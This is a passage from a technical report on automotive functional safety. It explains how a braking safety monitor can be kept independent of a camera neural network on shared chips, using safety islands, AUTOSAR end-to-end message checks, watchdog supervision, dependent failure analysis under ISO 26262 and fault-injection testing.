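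Texas Instruments (2025) says developers using its TDA4VL automotive chip can let Linux lower the core clock as the chip warms up, which avoids the need for elaborate cooling. That seems fine for cores that run only the neural network, but the safety monitor should not run on cores that Linux can slow down.

### Faults in the silicon

All the blocks on a chip share one layer of silicon, called the substrate. Small currents from fast-switching circuits can pass through it and disturb sensitive circuits nearby. In a fault called latch-up, part of a chip forms an unintended path between power and ground. The resulting large current heats neighbouring blocks and can lower their supply voltage. Partitioning software has no control over these effects.

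Chip designers can physically separate the neural network from the safety monitor, giving each its own clock, power supply, memory and area of the layout. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities* calls this the most effective approach and the most expensive, typically feasible only for new chips with explicit requirements for freedom from interference. Otherwise, designers have to detect and control the effects of interference.

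Annex E of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 draws, gives a method for estimating how well two circuits on one chip are separated. The method calculates β<sub>IC</sub>, a measure of common cause failures on the chip. These failures limit how much redundancy can help. If 10% of the first circuit's failures also affect the second, the pair fails at least a tenth as often as the first circuit alone, however reliable the second is.

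Annex E is a poor fit for the network and the monitor, though. eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits* notes that the annex was apparently written for lockstep microcontrollers. The annex gives no guidance on independence between different digital circuits, or between a circuit and the on-chip diagnostics that check it. A developer can use its list of measures but should be careful about quoting the resulting number.

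Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* expresses doubt that anyone can justify more than SIL 3, the second-highest level of IEC 61508, for a single chip. SIL 3 corresponds roughly to ASIL C or D, so this limit would not rule out an ASIL D monitor on the same chip as the network.

### Safety islands

A safety island is an area of the chip with its own cores and memory and, usually, its own power, clock and reset. Texas Instruments builds one into its Jacinto 7 chips. The company's *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) explains that the island has separate voltage, clock and reset domains and its own peripherals, so it can continue safety-critical work while the rest of the chip crashes, hangs or resets. "Isolation gaskets" connect it to resources elsewhere on the chip and tolerate faults there. Without such protection, an island core that read from a hung part of the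 chip might wait forever for an answer.

The island's main processor is a pair of Cortex-R5F cores that can run in lockstep. For random hardware faults, Texas Instruments' *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) rates the island at ASIL D and the rest of the chip at up to ASIL B, if the developer uses the recommended diagnostics. Some versions have an extended island with more cores and ASIL D access to DRAM. Using that DRAM brings back the contention that on-chip memory avoids, so the braking monitor should use it only for data that can arrive late.

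Separate voltage domains can still share parts of their power supply. In a power design for two Jacinto 7 chips, Texas Instruments (2021) connects the resets of the island and the main part of the chip to a single power-management chip. The reset signals are separate, but one fault in the power-management chip might affect both. The design therefore also monitors the input voltage and includes a watchdog.

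NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes a larger island on the Orin chip. It has four lockstep pairs of Cortex-R52 cores, 3 MB of common memory, its own crystal and voltage rail, and firewalls against the rest of the chip. NVIDIA rates it at about 10,000 million instructions per second. The geometric lidar check from the previous section needs about 600,000 operations every 10 ms. If each operation takes one instruction, a single lockstep pair would finish in about 0.24 ms.

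Getting the data to the island is harder. The check needs 192 KB of lidar points every 10 ms, far more than the island can receive over its two CAN connections to the car's control network. The points would have to arrive through the main part of the chip, so the monitor would need a way to detect late or corrupt data. The island also has no permanent storage, and the bootloader on the main part of the chip loads its software. The island therefore needs the main part to start, though it can keep running if the main part crashes while the car is driving.

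Abella and colleagues propose an island that would run a monitor, limit how programs use the main chip's caches and interconnect, measure how much the programs delay each other, and pause any program that exceeded its limit. They also suggest including a small, less precise accelerator in the island that could catch large errors by the main network. This might help with hazards that a geometric check misses, such as a red light.

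Abella and colleagues compare two ways to build the island. Designers can connect it directly to the main chip's interconnects, which lets it observe the traffic closely and react almost at once, but they have to adapt it to every chip. Or they can make it a chiplet, a separate piece of silicon in the same package. One chiplet design could serve many chips, and its watchdogs should have an independent clock and power supply by construction. But it would have a less complete view of the main chip and react more slowly. It would not share the main chip's substrate, but it would still share the package and its heat. Abella and colleagues give no measurements, and they had not yet worked out how their traffic monitor could observe an interconnect on another piece of silicon.

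### Where the monitor should run

Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) made an early argument for separate hardware in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. In a Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one endangers the system. They argued that protecting only the application was not enough, because an error in the operating system, middleware or microprocessor could still defeat the simple controller, even a formally verified one. Their System-Level Simplex combined hardware and software so that the system could survive such errors too.

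The best reason to run the monitor on the main cores is that it can check more there. These cores are fast and close to the sensor data, so the monitor might recognise hazards that a simpler check on a small core would miss. Isolation is of little use if the monitor approves a dangerous path. A monitor close to the software it checks can also react faster, as Stoppa argues for Linux. But the monitor would often share its power supply, clock and reset with the network. On both Jacinto 7 and NVIDIA's Orin, the main part of the chip also reaches only ASIL B for random hardware faults, so an ASIL D monitor there would need extra protection against them.

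Putting the monitor on a safety island resolves most of the objection that Bak and colleagues raised, since the island has its own processor and can run its own operating system. It reads data over short on-chip connections and keeps working when the main part of the chip resets. However, the network and the monitor still share a substrate, package, heat sink and board supply. A crack or severe overheating could disable both at once, and nothing on the chip could then be relied on to stop the car.

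**On a separate microcontroller.** The monitor and the neural network then share no silicon or package, and the microcontroller can still act if the main chip loses all power. NVIDIA's IGX Orin platform for industrial machines uses an Infineon AURIX microcontroller, which has its own voltage regulator rated ASIL D, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Features*. The drawbacks are cost, space and a slower connection. Sending the 192 KB of lidar points over a 50 Mbit/s link would take 31 ms, three times the monitor's period. The main chip could send a short list of obstacles instead, but a fault in that chip could then remove an obstacle the monitor needs to know about. A direct connection to the lidar would avoid this, if the microcontroller had a fast enough port.

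| Place | What the monitor has to itself | What it still has in common with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Main cores | Cores and private caches, if the developer reserves them | Often supply, clock and reset; always silicon, package, cooling and board supply |
| Island | Also memory, voltage rail, clock and reset | Silicon, package, cooling and board supply |
| Separate microcontroller | Also silicon, package and regulator | Board supply, the air inside the enclosure, and any data that passes through the main chip |

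Chipmakers combine these approaches. NVIDIA's 2026 safety brief for IGX Thor, the newer industrial platform, describes a design that uses all three: main cores, an island on the Thor chip and a microcontroller on the board. NVIDIA's Orin island also reports errors to an external microcontroller. This suggests that NVIDIA does not expect the island to handle every failure of its own chip.

The same combination would suit the example car. The braking monitor would run on the island, which is fast enough for the geometric check and close to the data. A small microcontroller on the board would watch the island and the chip's voltages, and start a safe stop if the island stopped responding. The microcontroller would not need the lidar points, so the slow link would not matter. Carmakers that want to save money by removing modules will dislike the additional chip, but it can be much smaller than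 a second computer that repeats the whole check.

Both chips would still get their power from the board. According to Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety*, IEC 61508 does not let systems that count as independent share a power supply if its failure could make all of them fail dangerously. In the example car, a shared supply may be acceptable if a separate brake controller can still stop the car when the board loses power. If braking depends on a command from one of these two chips, the microcontroller needs a second source of power.

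## Message checks and watchdogs

The braking monitor can have its own cores, memory, clock and power supply, but it still has to read the path that the camera network proposes. A firewall that blocked this data would make the monitor useless. The developer therefore has to deal with faults that damage the message in transit and with messages that harm the monitor when it reads them.

### A header for each path

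In AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection, the sender adds control fields to each message and the receiver checks them. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) allows this between partitions, virtual machines or cores on one chip, as well as between separate computers. It defines several formats, called profiles.

Suppose each path consists of 50 points of 16 bytes. Profile 4, which suits messages of up to 4 kB, adds 12 bytes:

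- The length (2 bytes) is 812, the size of the whole message.
- The counter (2 bytes) is 412, one more than in the previous path.
- The data ID (4 bytes) is a number that no other type of message uses.
- The checksum (4 bytes) is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which the sender calculates from the rest of the message.

The monitor recalculates the checksum and compares the ID and counter with the expected values. It checks for a message on every run and never waits for one. If the counter has not changed for too long, the monitor treats this as a timeout. The table applies the communication faults in ISO 26262 to path 412.

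| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Path 413 follows path 411 | Counter |
| Delay | Path 412 arrives 30 ms late | Counter, which has not moved in time |
| Repetition | Path 411 arrives again | Counter |
| Wrong order | Path 413 arrives before path 412 | Counter |
| Insertion | An extra message appears among the paths | Data ID |
| Masquerade | The monitor takes a diagnostic message for a path | Data ID and checksum |
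| Wrong address | The monitor receives a path meant for the parking program | Data ID |
| Corruption | A bit flips in one of the points | Checksum |
| Receivers get different data | The steering program's copy is corrupted, but the monitor's is intact | Checksum at the steering program |
| Only some receivers get the data | The steering program gets path 412, but the monitor does not | Counter at the monitor |
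| Blocked channel | Another program keeps the channel busy | Counter or timeout |

If a fault replaces a message with random bits, the chance that the checksum still matches is about one in four billion for a 32-bit checksum, but one in 256 for the 8-bit checksum in Profile 1. Profile 1 also uses the data ID to calculate the checksum but does not send the ID itself. As AUTOSAR points out, two IDs can then give the same checksum, and the receiver may accept a message meant for another program.

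AUTOSAR recommends a stricter response to checksum errors than to counter errors. A checksum error is rarely a false alarm, and a channel that has corrupted one message may have corrupted others that passed the check.

The developer also has to decide how much silence to tolerate. The monitor reads every 10 ms but a path arrives only every 50 ms, so four reads out of five normally find nothing new. AUTOSAR's protocol counts the good reads in a sliding window. If the monitor requires at least one good read in the last six, a path can be one run late without raising an alarm. If the paths stop altogether, the monitor declares the channel invalid 60 ms after the last good read, when the car has travelled 1.7 metres at 100 km/h. AUTOSAR's formula for the detection time is

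(window size − required good reads) × cycle time = (6 − 1) × 10 = 50 ms.

The result is 10 ms shorter because the formula counts from the first read that finds nothing. Meanwhile, the monitor can keep checking the last path against new lidar data, so a short silence is not dangerous in itself.

The code that checks the header needs the same ASIL D rating as the monitor, because a bug in it could let faulty messages through. In the method AUTOSAR prescribes for new projects, the runtime environment beneath the programs calls this code, so that environment must be equally trustworthy.

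### A valid header on a bad path

A message can have a correct length, counter, ID and checksum even if the path it carries leads into a stopped lorry. *FMEA Fault Models*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, calls a safety-related message "trustable" if it has not been corrupted, repeated, lost, delayed, misaddressed or sent under a false identity. This definition does not cover whether the content is right. Only the monitor, by comparing the path with the lidar data, can detect that the path leads into the lorry.

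Some timing errors also pass every check. Suppose a backlog in the camera driver makes every path half a second old. The paths still arrive every 50 ms with their counters in order, but the car has travelled 14 metres since the camera took each picture. AUTOSAR acknowledges that its profiles contain no timestamps and cannot guarantee that data is current. The developer can add the time the camera took the picture, if the monitor and the camera have synchronised clocks. This time should come from the camera, because if the network's software adds it when sending the path, an old picture gets a new time.

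The checksum also fails to detect a network that sends one path to the monitor and a different one to the steering program, each with a correct header. The monitor would then approve a path that the car is not following. To prevent this, the monitor can send the copy it checked to the steering program under a separate data ID, and the steering program can ignore paths from any other source. This delays the path by up to 20 ms, because it may wait 10 ms for the monitor's next run and the run may take another 10 ms.

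Under coexistence, the monitor must keep the car safe whatever path the network proposes, so end-to-end protection of the path adds little to the safety argument. The protection mainly helps the monitor discard useless paths early and detect when the network has stopped.

The lidar data needs this protection much more because, if the monitor runs on a safety island, the points reach it through the main part of the chip and it has no second source to compare them with. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E* (2020) gives the protocol's purpose as carrying safety-related data over a path that is not safety-related. The 192 KB of points would need a profile for longer messages, such as Profile 7, which suits up to 4 MB. The lidar, or rated software close to it, should add the header before the data enters the unrated part of the chip. Otherwise, the checksum would be computed on data that could already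 contain errors from that part, and it would not detect them.

### When reading a message harms the monitor

A valid message can stop the monitor or make it late.

If a bug makes the network send thousands of paths in a loop, a monitor that empties the queue on every run can run out of time. At 5 µs per check, 1,200 paths use up its 6 ms of slack. The monitor should read only the newest path. If the monitor also reports rejected paths to the network and the network has crashed, the queue for those reports fills up, and a monitor that waits for space will hang. It should drop the report instead.

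Queues with several readers need more care. Suppose a rated lidar program publishes a list of obstacles that both the monitor and the network read. The draft design in Eclipse S-CORE's *Architecture Concept* gives each slot in the shared memory a count that shows whether a program is still using it. A faulty network could mark every slot as in use and never release them, leaving no room for new data. The design therefore keeps the control data for QM readers and for rated readers in separate memory. If the lidar program finds no free slot, it assumes a QM reader is at fault and excludes all QM readers. The monitor's marks remain intact because the network cannot write to them. S-CORE's requirements against corruption, reordering, repetition and loss of data by lower-rated readers are rated ASIL B, so an ASIL D monitor would need further evidence.

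A lock lets only one program use a buffer at a time. If the network takes the lock to write a message and Linux then suspends it for 30 ms, a monitor that waits for the lock misses three runs. If the network crashes while holding the lock, the monitor may wait forever. The AUTOSAR operating system can limit how long a task holds a lock or turns off interrupts, but it cannot enforce these limits on a network running under Linux on other cores. The monitor should therefore not share a lock with the network.

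If the network replaces a path in the shared buffer while the monitor is reading it, the checksum will usually reveal the mixture of old and new points. But the monitor might verify the checksum in the shared buffer and then read the points again to compare them with lidar, and the network could change them between the two reads. Making the buffer read-only for the monitor does not help, because the network can still write to it.

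To solve this, the monitor copies the whole message into its private memory first, then checks and uses only the copy. Newer messaging software is designed to avoid copies. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse iceoryx* describes a system in which readers access the sender's data directly, because camera and lidar streams can reach several gigabytes per second. Avoiding the copy saves almost no time for a path, whose 812 bytes fill 13 cache lines and take 1.3 µs to fetch at 100 ns per line.

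If the network changes the buffer during the copy, the monitor can retry the copy, but only a fixed number of times. Otherwise, a network that writes continuously could keep the monitor retrying forever. After two or three failures, the monitor should act as if no new path had arrived.

The message's content can also cause problems before the monitor reaches the lidar check. A wrong number of points could make the monitor read past the end of its copy of the message or calculate for too long. A coordinate could also be "not a number", the result of an operation such as zero divided by zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic, any "less than" comparison with this value is false, so a rule that rejects points less than 2 metres from an obstacle would let the point through. A rule that accepts only points at least 2 metres away would reject it, because that comparison is also false.

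A safe read therefore has a fixed maximum duration:

1. Copy the newest message into private memory without waiting, with at most two or three attempts.
2. Check its length against a fixed limit, then its checksum, ID and counter.
3. Check its age and the number of points, and that every value is a real number in a plausible range.
4. Compare the path with the lidar data.

### Three kinds of supervision

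Firewalls and bounded reads prevent the network from interfering with the monitor. The alternative is to allow some interference, detect it and bring the car to a safe state in time. A watchdog detects interference by checking signals that the monitor sends at fixed points in its program, called checkpoints. AUTOSAR describes three kinds of supervision.

Alive supervision counts how often the monitor reaches a checkpoint. In the example car, the monitor should reach it once every 10 ms. Reaching it too rarely or too often counts as a fault.

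Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, such as reading the path and giving a decision. It can detect a run that takes 12 ms, or one that finishes suspiciously fast. AUTOSAR's version checks the time only when the monitor reaches the second checkpoint, so it does not detect a monitor that hangs between the two, but alive supervision does.

Logical supervision checks the order of the checkpoints. If a fault makes the monitor skip the lidar comparison and go straight to its decision, the signals may still be on time, but one is missing from the sequence. This works only if the developer places a checkpoint at each important step.

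Even together, these methods do not detect a monitor that runs every step on wrong data, such as an obstacle list full of zeros. A test with a known answer can help. For example, the watchdog could occasionally send the monitor a path that crosses an artificial obstacle and treat approval as a failure. The monitor becomes more complicated because it must keep these tests separate from real driving.

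The supervising software can fail too. In Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, a separate launch manager supervises the health monitor, but only with alive supervision. The chain of supervision should end in hardware, as in NVIDIA's design for Linux. According to the documentation for CentOS, a Linux distribution, an external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive.

The hardware watchdog needs a separate clock from the monitor. If the two share a clock and it stops, the monitor stops and the watchdog never reaches its timeout. Whether the clocks are separate may depend on how the chip is configured. For example, Infineon's guide to the watchdog on its TRAVEO T2G microcontrollers lists several clock sources, and a developer could pick the wrong one.

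### Whether the car can react in time

According to AUTOSAR, detection time and reaction time must together fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose a fault stops the monitor and makes the network propose a dangerous path, and the interval is 300 ms. In the first design, a microcontroller on the board should receive a signal every 10 ms and commands the brakes if none arrives for 25 ms. In the second, a watchdog manager on the chip checks every 20 ms whether at least one signal has arrived. If the monitor fails just after sending a signal at the start of a period, the manager can take up to 40 ms to detect the failure. It then stops resetting a hardware watchdog, which restarts the chip after another 20 ms. The table's restart time is the 1.7 seconds that Martins and Pinto measured for a small guest starting without Linux, and the other times are invented.

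| Step | Microcontroller commands the brakes | Watchdog restarts the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 25 ms | 60 ms |
| Send the command, or restart the monitor | 10 ms | 1,700 ms |
| Build up brake pressure | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 185 ms | 1,910 ms |

The first design has 115 ms to spare. The second takes more than six times as long as allowed, and faster detection would not fix this because the restart takes up nearly all of that time. A restart is therefore too slow to serve as the safety reaction, though it is useful for restoring the monitor after the car has stopped.

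### When detection is enough

Detection is enough if the failure triggers the watchdog, the vehicle can react in time, and stopping is safe. A parcel robot on a private site or a slow shuttle may meet these conditions for almost any failure of its monitor. The example car may meet them in city traffic, if a gentle stop in its lane is acceptable.

Stops also have to be rare. If interference silences the monitor once in 10,000 hours, 100,000 cars each driven 300 hours a year will make 3,000 unplanned stops annually, some of them on motorways. A developer who relies on detection therefore still has a reason to reduce the interference itself.

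Preventing memory corruption is much better than relying on a watchdog, which may never detect it. Detection is better suited to delays and crashes, because they are visible from outside the monitor and some of their causes are hard to rule out. Even then, an enforced limit on the network's memory traffic should make it rare for the monitor to run late, with the watchdog as a backup.

A vehicle that must keep driving after its monitor fails needs more than a watchdog to detect the failure. AUTOSAR allows the system to react by starting an "emergency operation" instead of entering a safe state, but something has to carry out that operation. At 100 km/h, a car that needs ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder travels up to 278 metres without its monitor. A watchdog can report the loss but cannot check the car's path during those ten seconds. The design must either prevent the network from stopping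 the monitor or include a second monitor that the same fault cannot stop and that takes over within the fault-tolerant time interval.

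## Dependent failure analysis of the shared chip

Firewalls, traffic caps, voltage supervisors and watchdogs each deal with some of the ways the camera network could disable the braking monitor. The carmaker also has to show that together they cover every plausible way, and that no single event can disable both the monitor and its protection. ISO 26262 calls this work dependent failure analysis.

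### What the standard requires

Clause 7 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* has nine requirements and calls for two documents, the dependent failure analysis and a report that verifies it, according to Eclipse S-CORE's index of the standard. In outline, the team collects possible dependent failures from its other safety analyses and judges whether each has a reasonably foreseeable cause, given how and where people will drive the car. It then defines measures against the plausible failures. A measure can remove the cause, weaken the link between the elements or control the effect.

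Pop and Igna's *Quality Engineering Framework for Functional Safety Automotive Projects* describes how two common analyses supply the starting list. Failure mode and effects analysis lists how each component could fail and what would follow, so it reveals components with similar failures. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to its causes, so it reveals events that appear in several places. In the example car, the tree for "the car follows a path into an obstacle" has two branches, because the hazard occurs only if the network proposes a dangerous path and the monitor fails to block it. If "low supply voltage" appears on both branches, that one event could be enough to cause the hazard.

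Clause 4.7 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018) applies dependent failure analysis to chips, and an annex adds 14 pages of examples. Part 11 is only informative. It gives possible interpretations of the other parts, and other interpretations can also meet the requirements. An assessor therefore can't reject an analysis just for departing from Part 11, but following Part 11 doesn't guarantee approval.

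An initiator, or root cause, makes several elements fail through a coupling factor, which is something the elements have in common. If a voltage regulator breaks, the fault is the initiator, and the wiring that feeds both the GPU and the monitor's cores is the coupling factor. The patent application *Detecting Shared Resources and Coupling Factors* (2022) points out that a coupling factor usually does no harm until a fault occurs.

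Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis using PSS*, a paper by engineers at Samsung and the design-software company Cadence, give the usual order of work:

1. Identify the initiators.
2. Find the possible coupling factors for each one.
3. Confirm that the safety measures prevent the failure or limit its effects.

If the measures are too weak, the team improves them and repeats the steps, because a new measure may depend on the same power supply or clock as the monitor.

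### Classes of initiator

Part 11 sorts initiators on a chip by their origin:

- **Random faults in shared hardware**, such as a clock generator, a voltage regulator or a common memory.
- **Physical events** that affect several circuits at once, such as a short circuit or latch-up.
- **The environment**, including temperature, vibration, moisture and electromagnetic interference.
- **Human error** in development, manufacture, installation or repair. A garage might load the wrong sensor calibration after replacing a windscreen.

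Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators* is a software checklist that covers shared resources (including libraries and configuration data), communication between the elements, information that several functions use as input, and unintended effects such as one program using up another's memory. If a decomposition requires diverse software, the checklist adds causes in the development process, such as a shared programming language, staff or cultural background.

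A shared library matters to this analysis only if the function and its safety mechanism both use it. For example, if the monitor and the network's software use the same mathematics library, a bug in its square-root routine could give both the same wrong distance.

The carmaker needs both the software checklist and the chipmaker's list. Eclipse S-CORE doesn't make chips, so it treats Part 11 as outside its scope and leaves hardware development to the hardware provider. A software checklist may therefore have no entry for an overheated GPU, and a chipmaker's list is unlikely to include the car's calibration file.

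Some failures cross the boundary between software and hardware. Jang and colleagues point out that if a fault corrupts a page table in shared memory, every core that uses it may hit repeated translation faults. The hardware fault then looks like a software crash. A software error can also look like a hardware fault, for example when a driver writes a wrong value to a clock register and makes a healthy core run too slowly. Separate software and hardware teams can each assume that the other has handled these cases, so each row of the analysis should have one person responsible for it.

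### The example car

Suppose the monitor runs on its own lockstep pair of main cores, as a separate guest under an ASIL D hypervisor. A microcontroller on the board commands the brakes if the monitor's signal stops. The table lists ten things that the neural network and the monitor share or could share.

| Shared item | Failure type | Measure | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory controller | Cascading, if the network exceeds its traffic limit | Hardware cap on all other initiators; obstacle list in on-chip memory | Calculated bound; stress tests aimed at a single memory bank | The chipmaker may not document the order in which the controller serves requests |
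| GPU driver | Cascading | SMMU confines the GPU to the network's memory; monitor does not use the GPU | Tests with wrong buffer addresses and repeated GPU resets | A GPU reset might block the interconnect |
| Hypervisor defect | Common cause if it stops both guests; cascading if it lets the network overwrite the monitor | ASIL D development; separate firewall in front of the memory | Supplier's safety case; fault injection | If the hypervisor crashes, the car has to stop |
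| Power rail | Common cause if the regulator breaks; cascading if a GPU surge lowers the voltage | Margin for the largest surge; voltage supervisor; separate regulator for the microcontroller | Voltage measurements during sudden GPU starts | A very short dip may corrupt data before the supervisor reacts |
| Clock | Common cause | Microcontroller compares it with its own clock | Tests with a stopped clock and a slow one | Errors too small to trigger the alarm |
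| Throttling | Cascading if the GPU overheats the chip; common cause if the fan fails | Fixed clock speed; rated software pauses the network when the chip is hot | Hot-chamber tests with power and memory traffic both at their limits | Dust and ageing make the cooling worse than in the tests |
| Camera input | Common cause, if the same event also misleads the monitor | Monitor uses lidar with its own calibration | Tests with blank images and wrong calibration | Heavy spray may blind both sensors |
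| Compiler | Common cause | Different compilers for the two programs; qualification of the monitor's compiler | Compiler test suite; tests of the compiled monitor | An error that the tests miss |
| Configuration tool | Common cause | Startup check of the chip's registers against a separately written list | Tests with deliberate errors in the tool's output | A mistake in the requirements behind both lists |
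| Boot firmware | Common cause | Firmware locks the protection rules before Linux starts; car cannot move off until the monitor is ready | Tests with interrupted starts | A restart on the road takes seconds |

At the memory controller, a hypervisor can also limit traffic from the cores, as *H-MBR* (2025) does, but it can't limit traffic from the GPU. The power-management chip needs an analysis too, and In Compliance Magazine's *Applying ISO 26262 to Power Management in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* lists dependent failure analysis as one of three standard tools for this. ISO 26262 has developers set a tool confidence level for compilers and other tools, based on whether a tool's error could cause a dangerous fault and how likely the team is to notice the error. ZVEI's guideline also covers this rating.

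#### One row in detail

Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform DFA (Dependent Failure Analysis)* is a template for recording the results. For each initiator, the team states whether it applies and why. If it does, the team records the effect, whether it matters for safety, the requirement that mitigates it, and whether the mitigation is sufficient. For the configuration tool, the entry could read like this:

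- **Applies:** yes, because one tool generates both the hypervisor's tables and the firewall rules.
- **Effect:** the tool rounds the network's 6 MB buffer up to 8 MB, and the extra 2 MB overlaps the monitor's memory. Both barriers then allow the network to overwrite the monitor.
- **Safety-relevant:** yes, because the monitor may keep running on wrong data.
- **Mitigation:** at startup, rated software reads the registers and tables and compares them with a list that a second engineer wrote from the requirements.
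- **Sufficient:** only if the check covers both barriers and the car refuses to start after a mismatch.

The template also links an insufficient mitigation to an open issue. A team that writes "no" in the last field should not release the car until it has closed that issue.

#### Moving the monitor to a safety island

Putting the monitor on a safety island would make the rows for the hypervisor, power rail and clock easier to address. The rows for camera input, the compiler and the configuration tool would hardly change, because programs on separate silicon can still share an input or be built with the same faulty tool.

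### Is the monitor sufficiently independent?

The table supports the claim that the monitor is sufficiently independent of the network only if four premises hold.

#### The list of initiators is complete

Nobody can prove that the list of shared resources is complete. Researchers on contention had mostly studied caches, the interconnect and main memory before *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* examined interference in the IOMMU, a component that designers add for protection (Arm calls its version the SMMU). A team that took its list from the earlier research would have left out the IOMMU. The 2022 patent application describes manual analysis in general as subjective and potentially incomplete.

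The application proposes using software to trace the circuit. The software starts from one input, such as a clock, and finds all the logic that the input can affect, called its cone of influence. It then does the same for a second input, and any circuit in both cones is shared. According to the application, this could take about a tenth as long as other methods. However, the method needs the circuit design, which a carmaker rarely has, and it cannot find a shared calibration file.

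The standard requires the team to identify plausible causes, which is more realistic than requiring a complete list. Some measures also work against causes the team didn't identify. For example, the microcontroller brakes the car whenever the monitor's signal stops, whatever the reason. A missed cause is much more dangerous if it corrupts the obstacle list but leaves the signal running, so the team should put most of its effort into looking for ways the monitor could get wrong data.

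#### Each measure works

A measure that handles random hardware faults may not handle design mistakes. A reader raised this in a comment on Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference*, which concentrates on hardware faults, and asked whether developing the lower-rated part more carefully could be enough. It might be for a small circuit, but for the camera network, Linux and the GPU driver could then not stay at QM.

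Barriers avoid much of this problem because they act on the effect of a fault. A firewall blocks a wrong address whether a bit flip or a programming error produced it. Detection is less general. Analog Devices explains that a chip's own diagnostics can supervise a QM function only if the designers developed the circuits behind that function to an ASIL. Otherwise the diagnostics don't cover enough faults, and the carmaker has to detect the effects elsewhere, for example with end-to-end message checks.

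#### The measures do not share a cause

The configuration tool could open both barriers, the hypervisor's tables and the firewall, at once. Both may also depend on the same boot firmware and the same engineer's understanding of the memory map. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that such common factors make redundancy less effective. One of its examples is a car that detects a steering fault and then relies on speed control to stop safely. The braking monitor's backup could have a similar weakness if the low voltage that disables the monitor also impairs the brake controller.

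To find such links, the team can repeat the analysis with the measures as the elements. For each pair of measures that protects against the same failure, the team lists what the two share. This could continue indefinitely, because each new measure, such as the register check added for the configuration tool, could also fail. But the team can stop when the remaining backup has its own hardware, power, clock and developers. In the example car, the microcontroller is such a backup if it has a second source of power and the brakes respond to it directly.

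#### The chip is used as its maker assumed

Like Red Hat's operating system, a chip is usually a safety element out of context, because its maker develops it before knowing which car it will go into. The maker lists the conditions its analysis depends on, called assumptions of use, and the customer has to verify them against the real car's safety requirements.

In Part 11, ISO gives the example of a chip whose memory corrects single-bit errors and reports each correction to the processor. The chip's maker assumes that a software driver will handle the reports, but the customer leaves the driver out to save processing time and programs the chip to send the reports outside the chip instead. That can be a good solution if something outside the chip responds to them.

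Customers can easily overlook an assumption among hundreds, especially when a software team changes a setting to improve speed. The best protection is to turn each assumption into a requirement with a named owner and a test. The team may then deliberately break an assumption only if it shows what replaces it.

A certificate for the chip therefore doesn't complete the safety case for the car. It covers only the chipmaker's analysis, which rests on the chipmaker's assumptions and did not include the network, monitor or configuration used in the car. In its analysis of one concept design, Texas Instruments leaves the board layout, the diagnostics and the assessment of common causes to whoever implements the design. This is a reasonable division of work, but it can leave gaps. For example, the chipmaker may assume a stable power supply and the board designer a maximum current, while the team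 that compiles the network sees neither assumption. Only the carmaker can check both assumptions and the compiled network against each other.

### Fault injection

The second premise needs tests in which engineers deliberately cause faults. *Experimental Analysis of FreeRTOS Dependability through Targeted Fault Injection Campaigns* (2026) distinguishes physical, hardware-based, software-based and model-based methods. A tester can, for example, disturb the supply of a real chip, change a value in memory with software, or simulate a fault in a model of the circuit. The FreeRTOS study uses software to inject temporary and permanent faults into the kernel of a small real-time operating system, in order to find out how the system fails rather than how often.

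Before the chip existed, Jang and colleagues used simulation to study what happens when several cores share memory and part of it goes wrong. In one test, the cores write to different parts of the same 64-byte cache line. About 85% of their steps are ordinary reads and writes, and the other 15% inject a fault, such as memory data that error correction cannot repair. At the same time, the test randomly changes clock speeds, switches cores off and on, or locks part of the memory.

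These disturbances can prevent recovery. To repair a faulty memory map, a core may have to send a request to every MMU and wait for all of them to reply. If an MMU is in reset because of a second fault, it may never reply. If an error occurs while one core has locked a memory region, the other cores may wait indefinitely for access. For the example car, the tests are a good reason to keep the monitor's data and the network's data in separate cache lines.

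The software generated hundreds of such combinations and recorded which disturbance delayed recovery most. Jang's *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis Using PSS*, the slides for the same work, reports that each failure mode of a shared resource led to ten times as many items to verify. Engineers writing the tests by hand would probably have missed many of them.

Jang and colleagues call the longest recovery time the maximum fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 uses "fault-tolerant time interval" for the time the hazard allows, so a team has to compare the recovery time with that limit.

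They also write that the results prove safety is guaranteed under various error conditions. This claim is too strong because the tests covered only the scenarios that the software generated, for one kind of shared resource.

#### What a clean result is worth

If a team injects 3,000 randomly chosen faults and the car handles every one safely, the team can be 95% confident that the car would fail to handle fewer than about one in 1,000 faults of the same kind. This result applies only to the kind of fault injected, and ISO's guidance on chips explains how to allow for that limit. If permanently stuck signals cause 60% of a failure mode, and a mechanism detects 99% of these and nothing else, it covers 0.60 × 0.99 = 59% of the failure mode, although a team that injected only stuck signals would measure 99%.

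Stress tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the access patterns and the combinations of heat, traffic and voltage that the team created.

### When the measurements are wrong

The load may also disturb the instrument that measures its effects. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano running an image classifier. The test program raised the voltage on a pin just before each run of the classifier and lowered it just afterwards. An external logic analyser recorded the pulses, and the Jetson's software logged the run times. Each test had 100 runs.

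To match the two records, the program first sent one long pulse as a marker. The analysis software treated any pulse above a certain length as a marker and paired the later pulses with the log entries in order. The marker was initially 200 ms long, but the classifier took roughly 80 to 250 ms on the processor cores, so the software treated some slow runs as markers and matched the remaining pulses with the wrong log entries. The summary statistics looked normal despite these errors. Swami and Chougule fixed the problem with a 1,000 ms marker and an 800 ms threshold.

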